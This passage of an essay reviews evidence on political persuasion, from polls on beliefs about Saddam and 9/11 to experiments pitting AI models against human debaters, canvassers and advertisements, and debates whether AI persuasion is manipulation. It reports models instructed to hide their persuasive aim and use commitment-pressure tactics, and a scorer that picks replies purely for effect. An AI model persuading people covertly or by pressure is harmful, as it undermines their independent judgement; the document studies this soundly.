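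| Belief and poll | Up to the invasion | 2003–2004 | 2006–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam was personally involved (CBS/New York Times) | 53% | | 31%, then 33% |
| Saddam was personally involved (Gallup) | 53% in August 2002, 51% in March 2003 | 43% in September 2003, 53% in December, 42% in 2004 | |
| Iraq was directly involved (Kull and colleagues' question) | 20% in February 2003 | 22% in June–September 2003 | 14% |

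Poll answers depended heavily on the wording. Many people who said yes to a yes-or-no question chose a weaker link when offered one, usually that Iraq had given al-Qaeda substantial support. The often repeated claim that seven in ten Americans blamed Saddam for 9/11 came from a poll in which 37% called his involvement only "somewhat likely". Even so, about one in five Americans believed Iraq was directly involved, and more than half believed in either direct involvement or substantial support.

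It is harder to show that the Bush administration created this belief. Gallup found 53% blaming Saddam for the September 11 attacks in August 2002, before the main public campaign for war that autumn, and the figure was no higher when the invasion began. The wider belief that he supported terrorists planning attacks on the United States barely changed, going from 86% in August to 88% in March 2003. The administration could still have influenced opinion before August, since Vice President Dick Cheney had talked on television in December 2001 about a supposed meeting in Prague between a hijacker and an Iraqi official. But Americans already knew Saddam as an enemy from the Gulf War, and the administration seems to have kept a convenient suspicion alive more than it created one.

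People's beliefs varied widely with where they got their news. Kull and colleagues asked about three false claims: that the United States had found clear evidence of Saddam working closely with al-Qaeda, that it had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that most people in the world favoured the war. Among those who relied mainly on Fox News, 80% believed at least one of these claims, compared with 71% for CBS, 47% for newspapers and magazines, and 23% for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. The NPR and PBS group was tiny, probably about 40 people. CBS viewers, rather than Fox viewers, were the most likely to say Iraq was directly involved in the September 11 attacks.

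People choose their news, so some of this gap must reflect differences between the audiences. To allow for that, Kull and colleagues compared people with similar politics. Among Republicans, Fox viewers believed the three claims 54% of the time on average, compared with 32% for those who used public broadcasting. Other differences between the two audiences may still explain this. Support for the war rose from 23% among people who believed none of the claims to 86% among those who believed all three. False beliefs may have led people to support the war, but supporters may also have picked up beliefs that justified it.

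### How late did the correction come?

Some false beliefs weakened faster than others. In May 2003, 34% of Americans thought that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. By late June, after weeks of news about their absence, this had fallen to 23%, where it levelled off. But throughout the summer, around half of Americans continued to believe that investigators had found clear evidence of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. It is easier to keep suspecting a secret link than to keep believing in the discovery of weapons that a search has failed to find.

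In 2004, the year of the presidential election, Gallup found that 42% of Americans still thought Saddam was personally involved in the September 11 attacks. In CBS polls the figure did not fall to 31% until September 2006, and a year later it was 33%. Stauber's *Saddam Did 9/11* reports that 40% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats held the belief in that last poll. This case fits well with Soros's claim that reality corrects the manipulator only after the vote. The claim may even be too hopeful, since a third of the public still held the belief six years after the attacks.

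Popper had relied on voters' experience to correct such mistakes. But most Americans could not learn from experience what Saddam did in 2001. They depended on the press and politicians, as they would for many foreign policy questions.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda suppose. He reasons that if our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good. Since humans depend heavily on communication, they must have evolved ways to filter it, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what he stands to gain. Mercier thinks they reject true claims more often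 than they accept false ones.

Mercier cites the small effects of election campaigns as support. He also cites research finding that Nazi radio increased hostility to Jews where antisemitism was already strong and backfired where it was weak. On this account, propaganda succeeds mainly by telling people what they are already inclined to believe, which matches the Gallup figures on Saddam.

Many people hold absurd beliefs, but Mercier thinks they usually hold them lightly. In 2016 a rumour spread that leading Democrats were running a child abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, while other believers left the restaurant bad reviews online. Most believers evidently took the rumour less seriously than they would have taken news that a child next door was in danger.

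This argument works better as a defence of people's private judgement than of their votes. A man who wrongly thinks his brakes work may die, but a voter who is wrong about Iraq loses almost nothing, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. So a belief like Pizzagate can influence how people vote even if they don't hold it strongly enough to go to the pizzeria.

### Agendas, leaders and repetition

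Mercier's critics can also accept that single messages do little and argue that campaigners have other means, such as control of the agenda. *A Secondary Analysis of U.S. Public Opinion Polls* (2007) cites research on American coverage of Iraq in which serving officials and military officers made up 72% of the people interviewed on camera. Another study it cites found that journalists largely accepted the administration's position on the weapons. In 2003, even vigilant viewers who checked official claims against what they knew about Iraq had learned much of it from the people making those claims.

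Voters also take cues from leaders they trust. *Follow the Leader?* (2012), by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, found that people often adopt their preferred politician's position on an issue, and much less often choose a politician because of that position. Kull and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern. Among people who planned to vote for Bush, those who followed the news very closely believed the three false claims more often than those who ignored it (54% against 40%). Among supporters of the Democrats, close attention went with fewer false beliefs (11% against 22%). If people simply learned the facts from the news, close attention should have gone with fewer false beliefs in both groups.

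Repetition also makes claims more believable. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to judge whether various statements were true. The students grew more confident in the repeated statements, including the false ones. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found the same effect even when people knew better. Reading that a sari is the skirt worn by Scotsmen made the claim seem a little more plausible to people who knew the skirt was called a kilt. The effect is modest, and these studies tested it on trivia that nobody has a reason to dispute.

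Field experiments would largely miss all three influences. When a president repeats a claim every week for a year, the control group hears it too, so comparing the two groups shows only the effect of one extra leaflet. The near-zero effects of campaign contact are therefore compatible with the persistent beliefs about Iraq. Soros's example concerns a government that every newsroom in the country followed, and it doesn't show that a consultant with a large budget could have done the same.

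### What can a consultant do?

In the last two months of a general election, a campaign can expect to change almost nobody's vote. It might gain 3 to 6 points on a ballot measure or months before an election, but the gains made months before an election will probably fade before anyone votes. A campaign that can afford experiments can find the voters who respond, but its canvassers can talk to only so many of them and work from a prewritten script.

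Experiments with language models should be compared with human results from similar conditions. If a chatbot moves people's views on a tax by 5 points, measured a minute later, the fair comparison is with an early canvass or a ballot measure, where human campaigners also gain several points. Comparing it with the one voter in 800 would be misleading. A model would clearly outdo the consultant if it moved more people than a skilled human did with the same task and time, or if its effect lasted through the final weeks of a campaign, when the other side is also campaigning.

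## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

In written conversation, the best AI systems now persuade people more effectively than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave people and models the same task in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary internet users to world champion debaters.

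The first three experiments concerned opinions on British policies. Each participant rated a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A computer chose at random whether the persuader was a person or a model, and the researchers did not tell participants which they had. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The models acting as persuaders came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers told them to persuade by providing information, because this had worked best in earlier experiments.

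### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The first group of human persuaders consisted of 132 online workers with no preparation. To find amateurs with more talent, the researchers held a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations. The best 87 then competed with the AI.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, choosing those they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same ones. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus that grew with their effect relative to the AI's.

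| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
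| 19 canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 1 week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. It was more persuasive than people on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again months later.

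Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that the average hid any people more persuasive than the AI. The most persuasive person, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. Most people held fewer than 20 conversations, so the statistical model pulled each estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

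In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Coaching and the speed limit

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the humans by inviting 43 of the debaters back and giving them a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written.

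After eight hours with the tool, the debaters wrote 19% more per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points in the first experiment. (The lead of 4.6 points in the table comes from a calculation that pools three experiments.)

In the second experiment, the gap in persuasiveness closed among participants who talked to a model that had to keep roughly to the debaters' speed and length. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write them, whereas the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in less than a second.

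Models don't reliably write 51 words when instructed to, so the researchers adjusted the target length every day. If the intended average is E, the model has averaged M words so far, and a share p of the conversations is complete, the new target is (E − pM) / (1 − p). For example, a model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would have to average (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words in the second half to bring its overall average down to 51.

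At human speed and length, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. This result may overstate the AI's relative persuasiveness, because the debaters achieved the same effect in fewer exchanges (4.7 on average, compared with 6.4 for the AI) and with roughly a fifth fewer words.

The AI fits far more material into a conversation than the debaters do, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of its lead. It doesn't seem to have a technique that the debaters lack. But a real campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down, so voters would talk to the faster version.

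### Asking for money

People can change a survey rating without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the persuaders asked for money. Eighteen canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

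Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

This is good evidence that the AI's lead is more than polite agreement on a questionnaire. But the most anyone could lose was an unexpected £1, and giving that away is much easier than signing up for a monthly donation. The canvassers also had no practice in the typed format, whereas the debaters had an hour and a half of it, and much of a canvasser's skill presumably depends on meeting people in person.

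### Elections in three countries

Human campaigners find it harder to change people's votes for well-known candidates than their opinions on policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change such votes before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

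Lin and colleagues measured preference on a scale from 0 to 100, with one candidate at each end, and asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. They then compared the people who had heard one case with those who had heard the opposing case.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference | Gap in stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 3.1 percentage points for Kamala Harris, 2.2 for Donald Trump |
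| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 8.4 for Mark Carney, 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the standard chatbots. Lin and colleagues also tested restricted versions, such as one that had to avoid facts.

News reports made the effects sound larger than they were. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes the Canadian and Polish chatbots as shifting ratings by ten points on average. But ten points is the difference in average ratings between two groups that heard opposite arguments. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each shifted ratings by about five points in Canada and Poland, and by about one and a half in the United States.

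The American chatbots had the most effect on the other side's supporters. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated*, reports a shift of nearly four points among Trump supporters. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate had less room to change their preference, but their stated likelihood of voting rose, by 2.6 points for Trump supporters and 2.4 for Harris supporters. Lin and colleagues think the chatbots gained votes both by winning over opponents and by mobilising supporters. In both the American and the Canadian experiment, they found no clear difference between the two sides in how much their stated votes changed.

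Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at around 2 to 3 points and call it larger than the average effect of political advertising. But the advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested in 2016 moved a candidate's rating by the equivalent of a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. If each American chatbot moved its audience by one and a half points, it did only slightly better than a single advertisement, though the comparison is rough because rating one candidate is not the same as choosing between two.

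The Canadian and Polish effects were much larger. One plausible reason is that voters knew some of the candidates less well. Carney had entered electoral politics only that year and Nawrocki had never held elected office, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before.

Lin and colleagues found their largest effects where party labels mattered least. In Massachusetts, about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot. Support rose by 14.8 points among strong opponents compared with a control group, and fell by 5.6 points among strong supporters who heard the case against. Among people without a strong view, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. Human campaigners also do better on ballot measures than in contests between parties, so chatbots seem to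 face the same obstacles as people.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had found that campaign contact late in a general election persuades almost nobody. Kalla later helped test chatbots against real advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with seven models and 19,145 Americans. The topics were raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents.

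In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the lower fees, and others discussed the subject with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. (These figures count people who expressed support, so they are not comparable with points on a scale from 0 to 100.)

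The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. Because of a technical fault, people who should have seen an advertisement against the increase saw a blank page. Chen and colleagues took their estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the advertisement raised opposition by 5.9 percentage points and the chatbots by 13.6.

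The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement and tested three newer models alongside xAI's Grok 4, which was also tested in the first. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, after subtracting the change in the control group. A Claude model came first and Grok last in both experiments. The models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, and in the second experiment only one conversation included a refusal.

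Chen and colleagues compared one conversation with one advertisement, but a conversation takes longer. The chatbots in the first experiment wrote a median of 614 words, which take two or three minutes to read, not counting the time participants spent typing replies. The video on college fees had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less. An advertisement may therefore be the better use of a voter's attention, especially if the voter would never agree to a conversation.

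### Why earlier studies found a tie

Until recently, most researchers thought AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is half a point on a scale from 0 to 100 if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error runs from about one point in favour of humans to about two in favour of AI.

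An older and larger review reached a similar result. In 2023, Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments involving 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and perceptions, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns*.

Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are much weaker than the models in the newer experiments. Seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. A model that writes one short message can't use its speed or answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found a tie under similar limits when they made the AI write like a debater.

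Hölbling and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the model, the topic and the format. They estimated that AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But they based estimates of five effects on only 12 results, and their analysis also suggested that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the analysis may fit chance patterns in the data.

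Experiments that changed the model and kept the rest similar give better evidence that newer models are more persuasive. Chen and Kalla had earlier found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements, in a setting much like the one where newer models outperformed the advertisements. According to Vargiu and Nai, Hackenburg's team studied 19 models in 2025 and found that a model's persuasive effect grew by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power.

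One of the seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined found AI more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for one of the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than human persuaders with a financial incentive to succeed, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong. The average of 0.02 was probably about right for the older models and short messages that made up most of the evidence, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive a 2026 model would be in a long conversation.

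### Text, strangers and paid volunteers

Nearly all this evidence comes from typed conversations. Campaigns do use text, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns experimented with AI texting before the 2026 midterm elections. But a canvasser talking to a voter in person can use her voice and face, and she speaks faster than people type. The speed limit result suggests that she would close some of the gap if she could convey more information in the same time, though nobody has yet shown this.

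AI can also persuade by telephone. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes an experiment that Ethan Busby and colleagues published in PNAS. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025, and an AI caller spoke with each of them about government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. The caller was OpenAI's GPT-4o with one of 14 synthetic voices, and the calls lasted two to three minutes, according to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). On average, opinions moved towards the side the AI argued for, and they moved more on defence than on aid.

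Busby and colleagues mainly tested whether a male voice would persuade people more than a female one, and found no meaningful difference. All the voices were artificial, so their experiment can't show whether AI or human callers are more persuasive on the telephone.

The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a doctor or a trusted local politician might do much better, since people take political cues from those they trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they didn't test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI to write their messages, but a campaigner could normally paste in prepared answers and spend less time typing.

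The most serious limit on applying the results to an election is who took part. The participants had joined a survey for pay and agreed to a conversation, and most people who receive a political message have done neither. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after enforced exposure. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee raised a similar objection to the American election experiment, writing that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments. The referee added that distraction, cynicism and reluctance might weaken the effect in a real campaign.

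Because participants were paid, the size of both effects is a poor guide to what a campaign would achieve. If only one voter in 50 would stay for a 14-minute conversation, a 13-point effect on those who stayed would move the average of everyone the campaign contacted by about a quarter of a point. Payment doesn't explain why AI was more persuasive than the debaters, though, because both talked to the same kind of volunteer.

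## Does AI persuade by argument or by getting round thought?

In the largest experiments so far, AI models changed people's minds most when they openly stated a lot of facts. This counts against Soros's claim that the strongest persuasion techniques work below the level of awareness. If he were right, the best AI persuaders would succeed by playing on emotions or exploiting a secret profile of each voter.

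In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the features of a persuasive model that a campaigner could change. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers took ten positions from opinion polls and used GPT-4o to help produce the rest, according to a preprint of the study. With so many positions, the results are unlikely to depend on a few unusual topics.

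### What makes a model persuasive?

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| A scorer that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same scorer (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 points, which could be chance |
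| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 points |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same basic conversational training. Among commercial models, which companies train in their own ways, extra size made no reliable difference. OpenAI probably used about five times as much computing power for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a larger persuasive effect (11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5). The March version also outperformed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was probably the same size, so the later stages of training must explain most of that difference.

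Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made little difference. Adding a scorer worked better. The scorer was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the scorer picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With the scorer, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could therefore run a strong persuader, but someone would first have to collect tens of thousands of conversations, so Soros's claim that money buys persuasion still has some force.

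Personalisation, which Cambridge Analytica had advertised as its great strength, gave the smallest reliable gain. The models received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than a point. Tailoring may still help, since even a model without a profile reads what the other person writes and answers it, but knowing about the person in advance adds little.

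The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and most of the others came from theories of persuasion, including storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (listening without judgement and exchanging personal experiences). Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction.

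This is good evidence against Soros's claim, since the techniques aimed at feelings and identity persuaded people less than the one aimed at reasoning. But models may be bad at deep canvassing, which people developed for doorstep conversations. And a nine-minute conversation can't test slower influences, such as hearing the same slogan every day for a year.

### Claim density

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable statements in a conversation. "Rents in the city rose by 9% last year" counts as a claim, but "families deserve better" does not. In the *Science* experiments, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasive effect. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75%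 among the commercial models.

The link was even closer in the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and other humans. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 claims per conversation for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the AI that had to write at human speed and length. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. This figure applies to differences between conditions and doesn't explain why one participant changed her mind and another didn't.

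Slowing the AI down also reduced the number of words it used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its claims. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points at the slower speed, while their enjoyment and feeling of being understood fell by only six or seven. They also found the slower AI more human.

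This account fits the debaters less well. The 54% rise in their claims after coaching was only about 1.6 per conversation, which implies an average of about three before and four and a half after. The slowed AI made 12 claims and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have persuaded people more, perhaps because they chose better ones or explained them better.

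### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for why messages with many facts persuade people. Suppose a model gives a voter 30 facts in favour of lower speed limits in towns. Each fact may persuade her a little. Or 29 may have no effect, and the thirtieth may persuade her because it is about cyclists and she cycles to work. Or she may remember hardly any of them but conclude that a case supported by so many facts must be strong.

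These explanations have different implications for Soros's objection. A voter who adds up the evidence, or finds the one fact that matters to her, is thinking about the speed limit. If she is impressed by the sheer number of facts, she is using a mental shortcut that a campaigner could exploit as easily with 30 weak claims as with 30 good ones.

Later claims seem to add less than earlier ones. At 0.3 points each, the unrestricted AI's 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, but its lead over the slowed AI was only 4.2. All three explanations can account for this, since a listener may tire, may already have heard the fact that matters to her, or may already think the case looks strong.

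### What happens without evidence?

Experiments on conspiracy theories give better evidence of whether facts cause the persuasion, because the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they found it convincing. Participants' confidence in their theory averaged about 82 out of 100 before GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it.

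| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 points |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing evidence clearly weakened the effect. The AI without evidence was just as friendly as the standard version and still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking participants to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. Costello and colleagues also compared what the AI had said in different conversations, and found that belief fell more when it used evidence and credible sources. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made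 little or no difference.

Deference to a machine that seems to know everything does not seem to explain the whole effect. Participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still about 11 points among people with fairly low trust. An earlier experiment cited by Costello and colleagues found a similar effect when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues conclude that people might do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence, which few people can do for whatever theory a stranger mentions.

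In a second experiment, GPT-5.2 sent a single message answering the participant's own reasons instead of holding a conversation. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. Much of the AI's success therefore seems to come from finding the right reply rather than from building a relationship or wearing the other person down.

The result for brief replies is only weak evidence against the idea that the number of claims matters. The AI used half as many words and made about a third fewer claims (18 instead of 26), and belief fell at least as much. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points. In the comparison between unrestricted and slowed AI, cutting claims by two-thirds reduced the effect by 4.2 points. If claims had the same value here, losing a third would reduce the effect by only about a point and a half, which the experiment could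 easily have missed. Its participants had also explained their reasons in advance, so the AI could aim its evidence at those reasons instead of trying one argument after another.

Removing the evidence changed several things at once, including specific facts, named sources and logical argument, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them matters most. Conspiracy theories are also an unusual case because the facts usually support the AI's position. However, Costello and colleagues point out that the chatbots in the Canadian and Polish election experiments also became much less persuasive when they had to avoid facts.

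### From opinions to actions

Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the welfare of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

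The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points. Leading them through a series of small commitments, from shared values to an explicit promise, raised it by 20.6. A model that could choose among the techniques did best, at 23.7.

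Across the eight strategies, effects on opinions had no clear relationship with effects on signing. The same was true across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment. This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because there were few conditions to compare and the strategies differed so little in the signatures they gained that a modest relationship would be hard to see. Opinions changed much more in conditions where participants said they had learned more, but those conditions did not produce more signatures.

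The explanation may be that different people responded. Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. These supporters already agreed but needed a push to sign. Campaigns need both to change minds and to get supporters to act, because an election depends on who turns out as well as on what voters think.

Some of the techniques look like a salesman's methods, and the models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. This is closer to what Soros feared. But participants could notice the techniques even without knowing that the model was trying to persuade them. When asked afterwards what they had experienced, they generally gave high ratings to the technique their model had used, such as making a plan or imagining how they would regret not acting.

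### Is it manipulation to give reasons?

Philosophers generally contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The victim isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. A manipulator might do this by lying or by quietly playing on someone's guilt.

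On this definition, a model does not manipulate a voter if it gives her true and relevant facts and tells her which side it is on, because she can see the facts and knows why she is getting them. The model in the petition experiments comes closer to manipulation because it concealed its aim, although hiding an aim isn't the same as hiding an influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes other accounts in which the deciding factor is a concealed intention, because people examine an argument less carefully if they don't realise what the speaker wants.

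Neither kind of account easily explains open manipulation. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the victim of a guilt trip often knows what is happening. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, milder than coercion. The series of small commitments may fit this description better, since it makes refusing at the last step feel inconsistent.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Google, try to distinguish rational persuasion by AI from manipulation. They call a model's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making.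 They admit the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Rational persuasion can still lead to a bad result if the listener lacks an important fact, as when someone persuades a babysitter to give a child a nutritious meal containing something the child is allergic to. A voter might reason well from the facts a model gives her and still reach a false conclusion because of what it left out. If a campaigner arranged the omission, it is hard to call the process harmless just because each fact was true.

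Other philosophers have definitions that cover this case. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Moti Gorin calls manipulation a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass the victim's reason. A manipulator can use people's ability to reason without caring whether the reasons he gives them are good.

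Gorin's account applies well to the scorer in the *Science* experiments. The scorer selected replies by how far they would shift the listener's view, whether or not they contained good reasons. The model may have no intentions, but a campaigner who knowingly uses such a system does. Few people would call it manipulation when a good barrister chooses arguments for their effect on the jury, but the jury know what a barrister's job is and hear from the other side.

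Susser and colleagues see the deeper harm of manipulation as a threat to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by testing. This matters for Soros's second defence of the open society, which rests on the value of individual freedom. If the paper is right, evidence that a model manipulated voters would not be enough to show that they had stopped making up their own minds.

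### More claims than anyone can check

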